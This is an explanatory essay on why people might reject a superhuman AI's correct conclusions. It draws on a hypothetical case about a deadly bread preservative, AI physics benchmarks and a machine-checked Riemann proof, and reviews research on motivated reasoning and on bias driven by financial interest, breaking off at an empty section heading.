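# Why people might reject a superhuman AI's correct conclusions

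## What it means to reject a correct AI conclusion

People reject a correct AI conclusion when they refuse to believe a true answer that an AI has reached. The problem matters most for superhuman AI, meaning an AI that reaches true answers in some field more reliably than the best human experts. Chess programs became superhuman in the 1990s, and AI may now be becoming superhuman at calculation in theoretical physics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents fifty unpublished research problems and judged that some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations. Hardly anyone has a reason to resist a chess move or a scattering amplitude. People are more likely to resist an answer when accepting it would mean losing money, standing or a cherished belief, or when they have no way to check it.

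Suppose a superhuman AI has an excellent record in epidemiology. On dozens of disputed questions that long trials later settled, it had been right far more often than the specialists. It now concludes that a profitable preservative used in most supermarket bread causes several thousand deaths a year. A regulator approved the preservative twenty years ago. Suppose also that the AI is right, but nobody in the example knows this.

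The maker could lose sales and face lawsuits. Its scientists could point out that people who eat a lot of packaged bread also tend to smoke more and earn less, so the AI may have attributed the deaths to the wrong cause. The officials who approved the additive would have to admit that they allowed something that killed people. They could reply that the law requires a trial or a known mechanism, and that they cannot ban a legal product based only on an AI's conclusion. Toxicologists who built careers on the safety studies could say that rats ate a hundred times the human dose for two years without harm. Loyal consumers, who have fed the bread to their children, could say that every few years somebody claims an ordinary food kills people, and that the alarm usually fades.

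All of these people have a motive for rejecting the conclusion as well as an argument against it. The motive does not make the argument weaker. A disinterested epidemiologist would also start with the maker's point about smoking and income. Other people have a motive to accept the conclusion. A firm that sells a rival preservative would gladly believe the AI, perhaps on no better grounds than the maker has for disbelieving it.

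### Four reactions

A person rejects an AI's conclusion when they say it is false or has not been shown to be true, but not when they accept it as true and consider it worthless or decline to act on it.

A toxicologist who says an AI's conclusion is false gives it a very low probability, say 2 percent. One who says it has not been shown to be true might give it 30 percent and ask for a trial. Both refuse to believe it, but the second must also say what evidence would show that it is true.

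An official with this kind of doubt can reject the conclusion and still act on it. If the AI's figure is 3,000 deaths a year and the official gives it a 20 percent chance of being right, the expected toll is 600 deaths a year, which may be reason enough to switch preservatives while the trial runs. Another official may fully believe the conclusion but do nothing, because the preservative also prevents food poisoning or because a ban would end a career. That official may find it more comfortable to say publicly that the conclusion is unproven. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what officials believe from their public statements or decisions.

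Calling a conclusion "true but worthless" sounds strange when lives are at stake, though a toxicologist might feel something like that about a death count given without a mechanism. The reaction is much easier to find in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. He had made it with the company's model Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language's library of mathematics, declared full confidence that the proof is correct.

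Much of the complaint that followed was about the proof's value. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that many mathematicians doubt the usefulness of AI proofs that nobody can fully understand. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, had already made the general argument in August that theorems and proofs were always the "residue" of mathematical work, whose product is human understanding. Someone who holds this view can still fully believe the Riemann hypothesis.

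In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something mathematicians can share and grasp, which the Lean code is not. They also warn that formal proofs, the kind a computer can check, do not eliminate error. Their complaint is mainly about what a proof is for, but they also hint at doubt that the conclusion has been shown. Real objections often mix the two, so it is worth asking an objector which one would remain if the other were resolved.

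### From training data to an answer

The Riemann proof is hard to follow mainly because of its length, but other AI conclusions are hard to follow because of how the model reaches them.

A language model such as Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. It learns from training data, which includes text, images and human ratings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers and data workers collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, clean them, and filter them to cut harmful content and duplicates and to improve the coverage of different topics. Critics can dispute these human choices.

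Next, in pre-training, a computer runs text through the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every possible next token, or word fragment). The computer then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats this process an enormous number of times. The model can predict the next word of a medical paper well only if its weights capture a good deal about medicine, although nobody enters medical facts by hand. Developers then fine-tune the model. People write or rate sample answers, or a program marks answers to problems with known solutions, and the computer again adjusts the weights slightly to make the better answers more likely.

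When a user asks a question, the weights normally stay fixed. The computer turns the question into numbers, runs them through the weights, selects a next token, appends it and repeats the process. Recent models write out long stretches of working before they answer, and they can search the literature or run programs along the way. In the physics test, Chandra and colleagues' figures work out to about 18,000 tokens of output per problem for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and about 143,000, roughly the length of a novel, for Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

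A sceptic can ask to see the weights and arithmetic, which are complete but mean nothing to a human reader, or the model's own explanation, which is readable but is also output and need not match the computation that led to the answer. In the additive case, the AI might have combined faint signals from hospital records, bread sales and genetic surveys in nine countries, none of them persuasive alone, using a pattern that toxicology has no name for. Each step could be sound even if no toxicologist would recognise the whole as a reason.

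Length alone can have the same effect. Landymore reported that the written version of the Riemann proof runs to about 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at twenty pages every day. De Toffoli and Duede explain that a proof is supposed to give reasons that do not rest on anyone's testimony, because in principle a reader can check it alone. No reader can do that with 17 million lines, so the reader has to trust the checking programs and the people who ran them.

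*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* expects mathematicians would probably accept a verified proof before anyone understood it. It also describes something close to a natural experiment. On the day Alpöge released the claimed proof, another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that he had written for humans to read. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in Masullo's draft. The proof Alpöge released was certified within a day, even though people could not read it, because it could be checked mechanically. No such check exists for a conclusion about deaths from a preservative.

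### Knowing afterwards who was right

The additive example is unrealistic in one respect, because it states from the start that the AI is right. In practice, people usually learn that late, if at all.

The physics test is a small, clear example. World experts supplied both the problems and the solutions. GPT-6 Astra ended with 49 of 50 correct, but Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in every one of these cases the corrected solution matched Astra's answer. No one had money at stake or a theory to protect. The graders naturally trusted the answer key they had been given, which contained errors.

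The same graders also correctly failed wrong answers. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 solved only 21 of the 50 problems in the same setting, and some of the weaker models' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert. A physicist who wrongly failed Astra and one who rightly failed GLM could both have been looking at an answer that differed from the key.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found this on a larger scale. They had physicists re-examine answers marked wrong on six standard physics tests. On the three tests built from public exercises and examinations, the physicists traced 148 of 152 cases (97 percent) to a faulty question, key or grading method, and four to the model. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because its key listed √6·P/18, which is the same number. The 97 percent can't be applied to all answers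 marked wrong. For these tests the physicists looked only at questions on which every attempt by a strong model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had been marked wrong, and a faulty key produces that pattern. On a harder set written by experts, the model's score rose from 47 to 79 percent after the audit, with the flawed questions removed, so about one answer in five was still marked wrong.

Historians select cases in a similar way. If specialists in a field dismissed a thousand startling claims and twenty turned out to be true, historians would write about the twenty. Their readers would conclude that specialists cannot recognise the truth, even though the specialists were right 980 times. Any collection of famous rejected discoveries has this flaw, so it is little help in estimating how often rejections are mistaken.

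If a superhuman AI is right in ninety of every hundred disagreements with specialists, then dismissing its conclusion is a mistake in ninety of them. But that record can include only questions that were later answered, and those may well be the easier ones. An AI's excellent record on questions that trials could settle is weaker evidence that it is right about a slow, diffuse harm that no trial will isolate.

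Some questions may never be settled. Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of advanced AI, made this point in *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)*, an interview with Rob Wiblin that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in July 2024. In engineering, a technology eventually works or fails. On other questions, he said, the most reasonable view might be a probability of 70 percent even with all the data, while people with an agenda act as though it were 100 or zero. If the AI gave the additive a 70 percent chance of being deadly, no single outcome would prove that estimate right or wrong. Someone checking the AI would have to gather all its 70 percent answers and see whether about seven in ten came true.

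### Who would listen

Shulman's larger claim in the interview was that trustworthy AI advisers could greatly improve government. His main example was COVID-19. Leaders could have learned early, from an adviser with a known record, how badly an outbreak would hurt them and which delays were holding up a vaccine. Politicians could also have cited the advice to deflect blame for controversial decisions, and voters would have known when a leader had gone against the best available estimate.

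Wiblin made the sceptic's case that many people would not trust such an AI "even if the track record of it is extremely good", for the same reasons that they are bad at judging whom to trust today. And politics is about power as well as understanding, so a party in opposition may prefer that the government's vaccine arrive late.

Shulman argued that much can change without the doubters being persuaded. Leaders already in power can have AIs that their own allies built or audited, and they have an interest in policies that work, so they can act on good advice before the public believes it. He also thought that if even 5 percent of voters took such advice seriously and switched sides because of it, the political effect could be enormous. Each voter who switches takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other, so if 5 percent of the electorate all move the same way, the gap between two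 parties shifts by ten points, more than enough to decide a close election.

The additive is a hard case for this reply. A leader wants results that voters notice and credit. Several thousand deaths a year, scattered across a country and recorded as heart disease, are nearly invisible, while a closed factory makes the evening news. Shulman recognizes the general problem. He says bad political tactics survive because the public blames the wrong people, and he proposes that voters ask their AI advisers who is responsible. That works only for voters who already trust the advisers. And if both parties defend the additive, the 5 percent have no party to switch to.

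Nor is all distrust the poor judgement that Wiblin's sceptic had in mind. Some of it is reasonable, in that the evidence a person actually has does not warrant relying on the source. Shulman himself remarked that most voters could make nothing of a model's source code and hundreds of gigabytes of weights. (He proposed, among other things, that rival parties train their own models and compare the answers.)

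Shulman was also less confident in the public than his reply suggests. He observed that people like news that flatters their side, and that someone who finds that an honest AI undermines a cherished faith may ask another AI for help in keeping it. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), which credits many of its ideas to Shulman, adds that people may gladly support a truth-seeking method while they expect it to confirm their beliefs, then turn against it once they learn that it won't. The bread company, for example, might well have praised the AI's record the year before. Shulman's best guess was still that the technology would, on balance, greatly improve understanding. Wiblin was hopeful too, since most people he knows would recoil from shutting out contrary information.

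The effect of the remaining disbelief depends on who has to act. Taking the preservative out of bread requires convincing one regulator or minister. But each person decides whether to take a vaccine, so even if a leader believes the AI and orders the doses, millions of people may still refuse them.

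## Motivated reasoning: why unwelcome evidence is judged more harshly

A parent who has fed the bread to a child for years would like the AI to be wrong about the preservative, and that wish can affect how the parent reads the evidence. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means letting what one wants to be true shape how one searches for, weighs or interprets evidence. Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they otherwise accept the unwelcome one.

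### From threat to objection

Motivated reasoning begins when a conclusion threatens something a person values, such as their health or their idea of who they are. *When Beliefs Yield* gives the example of death penalty supporters, who may cling to the belief that executions deter murder partly because it supports their identity as conservatives.

People apply a stricter standard of proof to claims they don't want to believe. According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, whose account is summarised in Dawson, Gilovich and Regan's *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, people ask "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one. Nearly every claim has something in its favour and nearly every study has a flaw, so people can usually find a reason to accept a welcome claim or reject an unwelcome one.

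People hold unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard, so they examine it for longer before accepting it. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people that they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency, an experiment recounted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Each person wetted a strip with saliva and watched for it to turn green. The experimenters told some people that green was a sign of the deficiency and the rest that it was a sign of health. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so this second group seemed to have the deficiency, and they watched the strip for longer before they accepted the result. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people also spent longer on arguments that went against their beliefs, produced more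 refutations of them and judged them weaker.

The search ends when the person finds a good enough flaw. The parent remembers that people who eat a lot of packaged bread also smoke more, feels that this settles it, and never asks whether the AI had already adjusted for smoking. This doesn't feel like cheating because, according to Kunda, people don't notice that they have recalled only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to. She calls this the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she borrowed.

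In a 1987 experiment, Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risk as serious. Among the men, caffeine consumption made no difference. If the women had doubted the article because people who consume a lot of caffeine generally believe it is harmless, the men who consumed a lot would presumably have doubted it too.

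In a follow-up with B. R. Sherman, Kunda found that readers threatened by a caffeine study still recognised which parts of its method were strong and which were weak, but rated every part somewhat lower. Motivated reasoning therefore has limits, and a strong argument can still persuade people who don't welcome its conclusion.

Searching for flaws in an unwelcome claim can even improve a person's reasoning. Dawson and colleagues gave 44 Cornell undergraduates a questionnaire about how emotional they were, told them whether they scored high or low, and asked them to test a rule about a group of monks and rabbis. In half the conditions, the rule was that all the low scorers had died early; in the other half, that all the high scorers had. Each student saw four cards, reading "low", "high", "early death" and "late death", with the other fact about each person on the back. To test the rule about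 low scorers, a student must turn over "low" and "late death", because only those two can reveal a low scorer who lived long. Most people miss the second card. Among students whose own type the rule linked to early death, 46 percent chose the correct cards, compared with 10 percent of the other students.

A critic who wants to reject a study's result may find a real flaw that everyone else has missed. The critic is still biased if they would have let the same flaw pass in a study with a welcome result.

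Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tested for this double standard in 1979 (details in Guess and Coppock 2020). They selected 48 of 151 Stanford undergraduates, 24 who firmly supported capital punishment and 24 who firmly opposed it. Every student read about two invented studies, one that found the death penalty deterred murder and one that found it did not. The experimenters varied which research method went with which finding. Students then rated how well each study had been conducted, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other study −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3, respectively.

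After seeing only a study's result, students on both sides moved towards it. Many turned against the unwelcome study only after the experimenters gave them a card criticising its methods. Kunda took this to mean that people try to refute unwelcome evidence and believe it if they cannot.

The experiment is better known for the claim that mixed evidence polarizes people. Supporters of capital punishment reported becoming 1.5 points more in favour of it, and opponents 1.7 points more against. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got very similar ratings of the two studies. But they also randomly assigned other participants to see different amounts of evidence for each side, which the 1979 experiment had not done. These participants moved in the direction of the evidence, whichever side they had started on. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* had already found that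 polarization after mixed evidence does occur, but infrequently.

A person can therefore judge a study harshly and still believe its conclusion a little more than before. A toxicologist who writes a harsh review of the AI's analysis of the preservative may have gone from thinking its conclusion 2 percent likely to be correct to thinking it 10 percent likely while writing the review.

### The objections people reach for

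In the 1979 study, the experimenters supplied sensible methodological complaints. Clark, Kerry and colleagues (2025), in *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery*, tested how far people would go beyond such complaints. In five experiments, 7,040 American adults read short research summaries with varying conclusions. One summary described a survey of 1,278 people and concluded either that liberals were more open-minded than conservatives about unwelcome science or the reverse. The methods and the rest of the wording were identical.

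The first two experiments, with 397 and 599 participants, focused on whether people objected that the summary was hard to understand, or that research could not answer the question at all because the issue was too complex or the question made no sense. The results were mixed. In the first experiment, people found the open-mindedness summary more confusing when it favoured the other political side, but there was no such effect for a summary about whether men or women made better mentors. A third summary, about diversity programmes, did not offend people as the experimenters had planned. In the second experiment, the offensive versions had almost no effect on confusion but made people slightly more willing to say that data could not answer the question.

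The next two experiments gave more consistent results. Clark and colleagues recruited 802 and then 3,222 people to match the census, and showed them a summary saying that either liberals or conservatives were more intolerant. Both sides tended to call the summary less clear when it went against them, although among liberals in the smaller experiment this difference could have been due to chance. Both also agreed more, when the summary went against them, that research could not answer the question. In the larger experiment, they also gave more weight to personal experience and trusted science in general slightly less. An attempt to manipulate people's wish to suppress the findings did not work.

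The last experiment, with 2,020 people, added many more complaints. Some, such as calling the authors bigots, came from Schopenhauer's satirical guide to winning arguments, and others from a wartime American manual for saboteurs, which recommends referring everything to a committee and haggling over wording. The table shows how much agreement changed, in points on a seven-point scale, when the summary portrayed the reader's own side as the intolerant one. The figures are estimates for a moderately liberal and a moderately conservative reader.

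| Complaint | Liberal reader | Conservative reader |
|---|---|---|
| The writing is incomprehensible | +0.31 | +0.67 |
| Research cannot answer this question | +0.45 | +1.09 |
| The sample is too small | +0.46 | +0.99 |
| Talking to a few people would tell us more than numbers | +0.32 | +0.44 |
| The researchers are unintelligent | +0.34 | +0.74 |
| The researchers use their high intelligence to manipulate people | +0.55 | +1.14 |
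| This is old news | +0.33 | +0.30 |
| This is preposterous | +0.68 | +1.78 |

Averaged over all fourteen measures, the shift was about half a point for liberals and one point for conservatives. The larger shift for conservatives may be partly due to this particular summary, since liberals reacted more strongly on some measures in the first two experiments. The effects also depended on the topic. When the same 2,020 people read that protégés benefit more from male mentors, compared with a milder finding about same-sex mentors, the effects on confusion, sample size, anecdotes and "old news" were below the usual threshold for a small effect.

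Several of the complaints contradict each other. For example, participants could object that a study needed a much larger sample or that it should have been replaced by conversations with a few people, and that its finding was preposterous or that it was old news. Clark and colleagues interpret this as a kind of overkill, in which people use every available reason at once. Their evidence for that is weaker than it sounds, because each participant saw only one complaint from each contradictory pair about any one summary. The experiment shows that offence makes both complaints in a pair more popular, but not that any single reader held both about the same study.

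The participants also chose from a list, and agreeing with "The sample is too small" when it appears on a screen takes less conviction than thinking of it. The table shows changes in agreement, so a reader may have moved half a point and still have disagreed with the complaint. The breadth of the pattern is still hard to explain away, since agreement with every complaint rose on both sides, including several that have nothing to do with the study's quality.

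### Whether better reasoners are more biased

If people use reasoning to defend their beliefs, the best reasoners might be the best at defending theirs. That would be worrying for a superhuman AI, because the people most able to check its conclusions would also be the most skilled at finding reasons to reject them.

Dan Kahan and colleagues tested the idea in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* by giving 1,111 Americans a table of numbers that is easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* works through an example. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while in cities without it crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75 percent of the cities with gun control and 84 percent of those without it, so on these figures the cities with gun control did better. Readers can easily reach the opposite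 conclusion, that gun control increases crime, if they compare only 223 with 107.

When Kahan's team presented such numbers as results for a skin cream, people with better numerical skills were much better at interpreting them. When the same numbers were about a gun ban, liberals and conservatives diverged, and the most numerate diverged most. The usual explanation is that people ask "must I believe this?" when they dislike an answer. A numerate person who likes the tempting answer stops there, while one who dislikes it does the division and finds the error. Less numerate people get it wrong whether or not they like the tempting answer.

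The finding that numerate people are more prone to politically motivated reasoning has mostly failed to replicate. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent team that found the effect (in Australia), six that did not, and three that had mixed results. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), for example, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration. Participants' politics biased their answers, but the more numerate participants were no more polarized than the others.

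Defenders of the original result responded to the early failures to replicate it. A guest post on Kahan's own research site examined whether one of these studies was a convincing replication (Cultural Cognition Project, 2017). Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters argued that the failures might come from small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore ran the test on 2,355 Americans from a nationally representative panel, after confirming with one of the original authors that the panel was good enough. The test covered gun control and four other divisive topics.

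People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. People with stronger numerical skills read it more accurately, and their advantage was almost the same whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the topic of the original study, a welcome answer if anything helped the less skilled more. It raised accuracy by 19 points among people with below-average numerical skill and by 2 points among the more skilled, although the difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

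Other work gives little support to the fear that skill makes people more biased. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that numerate people treated two fictitious studies more evenly, but was inconclusive about whether numeracy changed how strongly people favoured the study that suited them. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found very little motivated reasoning across a range of contested scientific issues, and found that better reasoners generally held more pro-science beliefs.

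Making the answer easier to see seems to help. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, showed British participants a similar table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism. Participants who scored low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism read the table correctly 70.5 percent of the time when it showed support falling and 52.3 percent when it showed support rising. High scorers tended to show the opposite pattern. A written explanation of the arithmetic reduced this bias only slightly, but in a second experiment, putting the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. The data were noisy, though. High scorers did much better on one version of the skin-cream table than on the other, which political views don't explain.

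### Telling a motive from a prior belief

Suppose a bathroom scale shows that you lost twenty kilos overnight. You would suspect the scale, however much you wanted to lose weight. If it had shown the same weight as last week, you would not have questioned it. You hold the surprising reading to a higher standard because you already have good reason to think it is wrong.

A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before they see new evidence. Two people with different priors should judge the same study differently, even if neither cares how it turns out. A toxicologist who has seen forty careful studies find a preservative safe has grounds to suspect a mistake if the forty-first links it to thousands of deaths. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s raised this objection to research on motivated reasoning, arguing that every result could be explained without motives. The objection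 applies to the 1979 death penalty study, because supporters and opponents already believed different things about deterrence. It also applies to the saliva test, because a student who feels healthy has reason to wait a little longer before accepting a result that means illness.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that swapping a study's conclusion, a design they call "Outcome Switching", often fails to isolate a motive, because the new conclusion also fits differently with what the reader already believed. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto, 2019) defended a large review of partisan bias partly on the grounds that it had counted only studies that allow the strongest inferences, with both liberals and conservatives judging the material. Including both groups answers the charge that only one side was tested, but the two sides still start from different beliefs.

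Clark and colleagues recognise the difficulty in their own experiments. A reader who finds a result wildly implausible may sensibly conclude that the sample was too small or the researchers incompetent. Clark and colleagues therefore also asked about the clarity of the writing, which does not change when "liberal" and "conservative" are swapped. A sceptic could reply that implausibility affects this judgement too, since someone who reads that a study found water running uphill may honestly wonder whether they have misunderstood it.

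*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) describes a clever attempt to get around this problem. People first give their median estimate of a politically charged figure, such as the change in crime under a certain president, so that they consider the truth equally likely to lie above or below it. They then receive a message that their estimate is too low or too high, and judge whether it came from a truthful source or a false one.

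The person thought their first answer was equally likely to be too high or too low. To them, a truthful source therefore had a 50 percent chance of sending "too low", and so did a source that always sends the opposite of the truth, so the message gave no clue about which source sent it. Someone who began by thinking the two sources equally likely should still think so, whatever they believed about crime. Yet people trusted the message more when it suited their politics. Thaler found evidence of this on immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. The argument assumes that people report their true midpoint, and someone who shifts their first answer away from it could look biased on the second.

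Other researchers ask people in advance how they would respond to evidence. UCLA Anderson Review's *Closely Held Political Beliefs Often Immune to Conflicting Information* describes a study by Matthew Lilley and Brian Wheaton in which about 2,000 people answered questions on topics such as crime and policing. Some learned that the two largest cities with Republican mayors had 13.5 murders per 100,000 people in 2020, against 6.7 in the two largest with Democratic mayors. Their view on whether Democratic mayors' policies cause more crime did not change at all. Others, asked what they would believe if FBI data showed those figures, predicted that they would change their minds a good deal. Lilley and Wheaton take this as a sign that people trusted the source, and conclude that motive explains the failure to update. People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. Murder rates in four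 cities are weak evidence about the effect of a party's policies, so the people who kept their view may have been more sensible than those who expected to change it.

Some experiments create the motive. Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000) describe one from 1986 in which John Jemmott and colleagues invented an enzyme deficiency and led some participants to believe that they had it. Those participants rated it as less serious than the others did. Nobody could have had prior beliefs about an invented condition, but participants who thought they had it and felt fine had some evidence that it was mild. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) describes another version, with unequal payoffs for different answers, and predicts that motives have more effect when two explanations fit the data almost equally well.

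*Self-Affirmation Reduces Biased Processing of Health-Risk Information* (1998) tested the effect of weakening the motive. Half of 66 women students recalled their past acts of kindness before reading about caffeine and breast disease. Heavy caffeine drinkers who had done this read the evidence with less bias. Recalling acts of kindness provides no information about caffeine, so a change in prior belief is unlikely to explain the result. The sample was small, however. Vohs (2019) reports that people considered a test of hidden attitudes more valid when it gave them a flattering result than when it gave others the same result, and that an experiment comparing motives and expectations as explanations favoured motives.

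In a large survey by Stagnaro and colleagues, politically welcome answers had an advantage of 9.3 points, which fell only to 8.1 when the researchers controlled for what each person already believed about the policy. Prior belief had a separate effect of about 6 points. So motive or identity seems to have an effect that prior belief does not explain, but on this task it changed fewer than one answer in ten.

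None of these designs can show whether a particular critic's reasoning is motivated. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of two analysts reading the same reports of election irregularities. One honestly updates a strong prior, while the other looks for support for the outcome they favour. They may reach the same conclusion, and only their intermediate steps would show the difference, but in human critics those steps are mostly hidden. A prior may also be the product of earlier motivated reasoning. A company scientist who has spent twenty years asking "must I believe this?" about every worrying study will sincerely estimate the danger as very low, and will correctly apply that estimate to the AI's conclusion.

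### People who see nothing wrong with it

Kunda and most later researchers assumed that people disapprove of motivated reasoning and must hide it from themselves. In *Believe What You Will*, a doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, Jettinghoff (2025) asked people whether they disapproved of it. Most approved of letting aims other than accuracy guide beliefs about facts. Some accepted social or emotional aims, such as fitting in or feeling better, but approval was strongest for moral aims.

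Participants who approved of social and emotional bias showed a self-serving bias, while those who disapproved did not. But in the last two experiments, even people who said that only evidence should count were more willing to treat an anecdote as evidence when they had a moral reason to want its conclusion to be true.

In four studies, Jettinghoff found people treating a single story, or one layman's opinion, as evidence because it was welcome. A strong prior can justify extra suspicion of a good study with an unwelcome result, but whether it can justify this is much less clear. Agreement with what people already know hardly turns a weak kind of evidence into a strong one, even if, as a defender of priors could argue, it makes the source look somewhat more reliable.

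Pointing out the bias will have little effect on someone who openly holds that a decent person should not believe certain things. They may see refusing to believe an AI's conclusion about, say, differences between groups of people as a matter of loyalty or decency, and would consider the demand for neutrality to be the mistake.

### The same objections to an AI's answer

People could use many of the complaints in Clark and colleagues' list against an AI without changing a word. They could say that the sample is too small, that the issue is too complex for research, that a committee should look at it first, or that their family has eaten this bread for thirty years. None of these complaints depends on who did the analysis, and the one about sample size may be correct about the preservative.

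Insults used against human experts need more adjustment to fit an AI. People can't call a model a bigot in quite the way they would a professor, so they are likely to direct that charge at the company that built it or at the training data. It will be hard to keep calling a system unintelligent if it has an excellent record. The charge of "using high intelligence to manipulate people" fits a superhuman AI better than it fitted a psychologist, and a listener may have no way to rule it out.

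People may also complain that an AI's reasoning is incomprehensible, but this complaint is much weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it was in the experiments. There, both groups read the same plain paragraph, so a difference in the text could not explain why offended readers were more confused. An AI's conclusion drawn from faint signals in nine countries' records may baffle everyone, including readers who would be glad if it were true. To test whether motive adds to the confusion, a researcher would have to show other readers an equally opaque analysis that clears the preservative, and compare how many in each group complain that they can't follow it.

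## Financial interest: sincere bias and deliberate doubt

The company that makes the preservative has a vested interest in the AI's conclusion, meaning that it will gain or lose money depending on whether other people accept the conclusion. A parent who dislikes the conclusion can only argue with it, but the company can also hire scientists, lawyers and advertisers.

Some people with a financial interest in rejecting a finding sincerely come to believe it is false. Others dispute it even though they know or suspect it is true. The two groups may raise identical objections, but they respond differently to evidence. A better study might persuade a sincere doubter, but it gives a company that privately believes the finding more reason to attack the study.

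### Believing what pays

Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, describe experiments in which pairs of students argued over a lawsuit by an injured motorcyclist who was suing a driver for 100,000 dollars. The experimenters assigned one student to each side, gave both the same 27 pages of evidence from a real Texas case, and asked them to guess privately what a judge had awarded. A guess within 5,000 dollars of the actual award earned a bonus. The pair then tried to agree on a settlement, which determined their pay, and both lost more money the longer they took.

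When students knew their side before they read the evidence, those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,500 more than those playing the driver, and 28 percent of the pairs never settled. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and 6 percent of the pairs never settled. Much of the bias therefore arose while they were reading. The bonus was only a dollar, but the other student never saw the guess, so shading it could not help anyone in the negotiation. In another experiment, asking students to list the weaknesses of their own case cut the share of failed negotiations from 35 percent to 4 percent.

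Professionals with real money at stake behaved similarly. Babcock and Loewenstein asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to theirs for setting pay. The unions tended to list districts that paid more.

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people suspected that the bankers who had bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors had known the loans were bad. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong (2014) looked up what 400 managers in this business had done with their own homes. A manager who saw the crash coming could have sold or put off buying, but on average they did neither. They timed the market no better than lawyers and financial analysts who didn't work in housing, and some groups of managers bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones while prices were near their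 peak.

These purchases are better evidence of what the managers believed than anything they said afterwards. The average could still hide a minority who knew, and even managers with doubts might have been reluctant to sell the family home. The study also doesn't show that money produced the optimism, since people who were already confident about housing may have been more likely to take the job.

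In *Mindful Economics*, Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2016) offer an explanation of how money could produce sincere bias. In their account, people keep a convenient belief as long as its benefit to them, such as peace of mind or enthusiasm for the job, exceeds their expected loss from being wrong. That expected loss is the probability that the belief is false multiplied by what they themselves would lose if it were.

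Suppose a manager at the preservative maker gets a benefit worth 50,000 dollars from believing that the product is safe, but at some level suspects a 30 percent chance that the AI is right. If being wrong would cost the manager 100,000 dollars in lost reputation, the expected cost is 30,000 dollars, which is less than the benefit, so the manager keeps the belief. If the manager were personally liable for a million dollars, the expected cost would be 300,000 dollars, and the manager would look at the evidence again. The thousands of deaths affect this calculation only to the extent that the manager cares about strangers or is personally at risk from eating the bread.

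Nobody does this calculation consciously, and anyone who did would struggle to keep believing. Bénabou and Tirole suppose that people get much the same result by not looking for bad news, not dwelling on it and forgetting it. The housing managers are hard for the theory to explain, because they risked their own savings on the belief. A defender could answer that their salaries and bonuses depended on the belief even more than their savings did.

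In *Groupthink* (2013), Bénabou argued that denial can also spread through a firm. If the directors ignore the warning and keep selling, the eventual lawsuits grow, and so does the loss facing an employee whose job and pension depend on the company. The truth becomes more painful to think about, so the employee has more reason to avoid it too. A whole company can come to believe something false this way without anyone ordering others to lie.

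### Disputing what one knows

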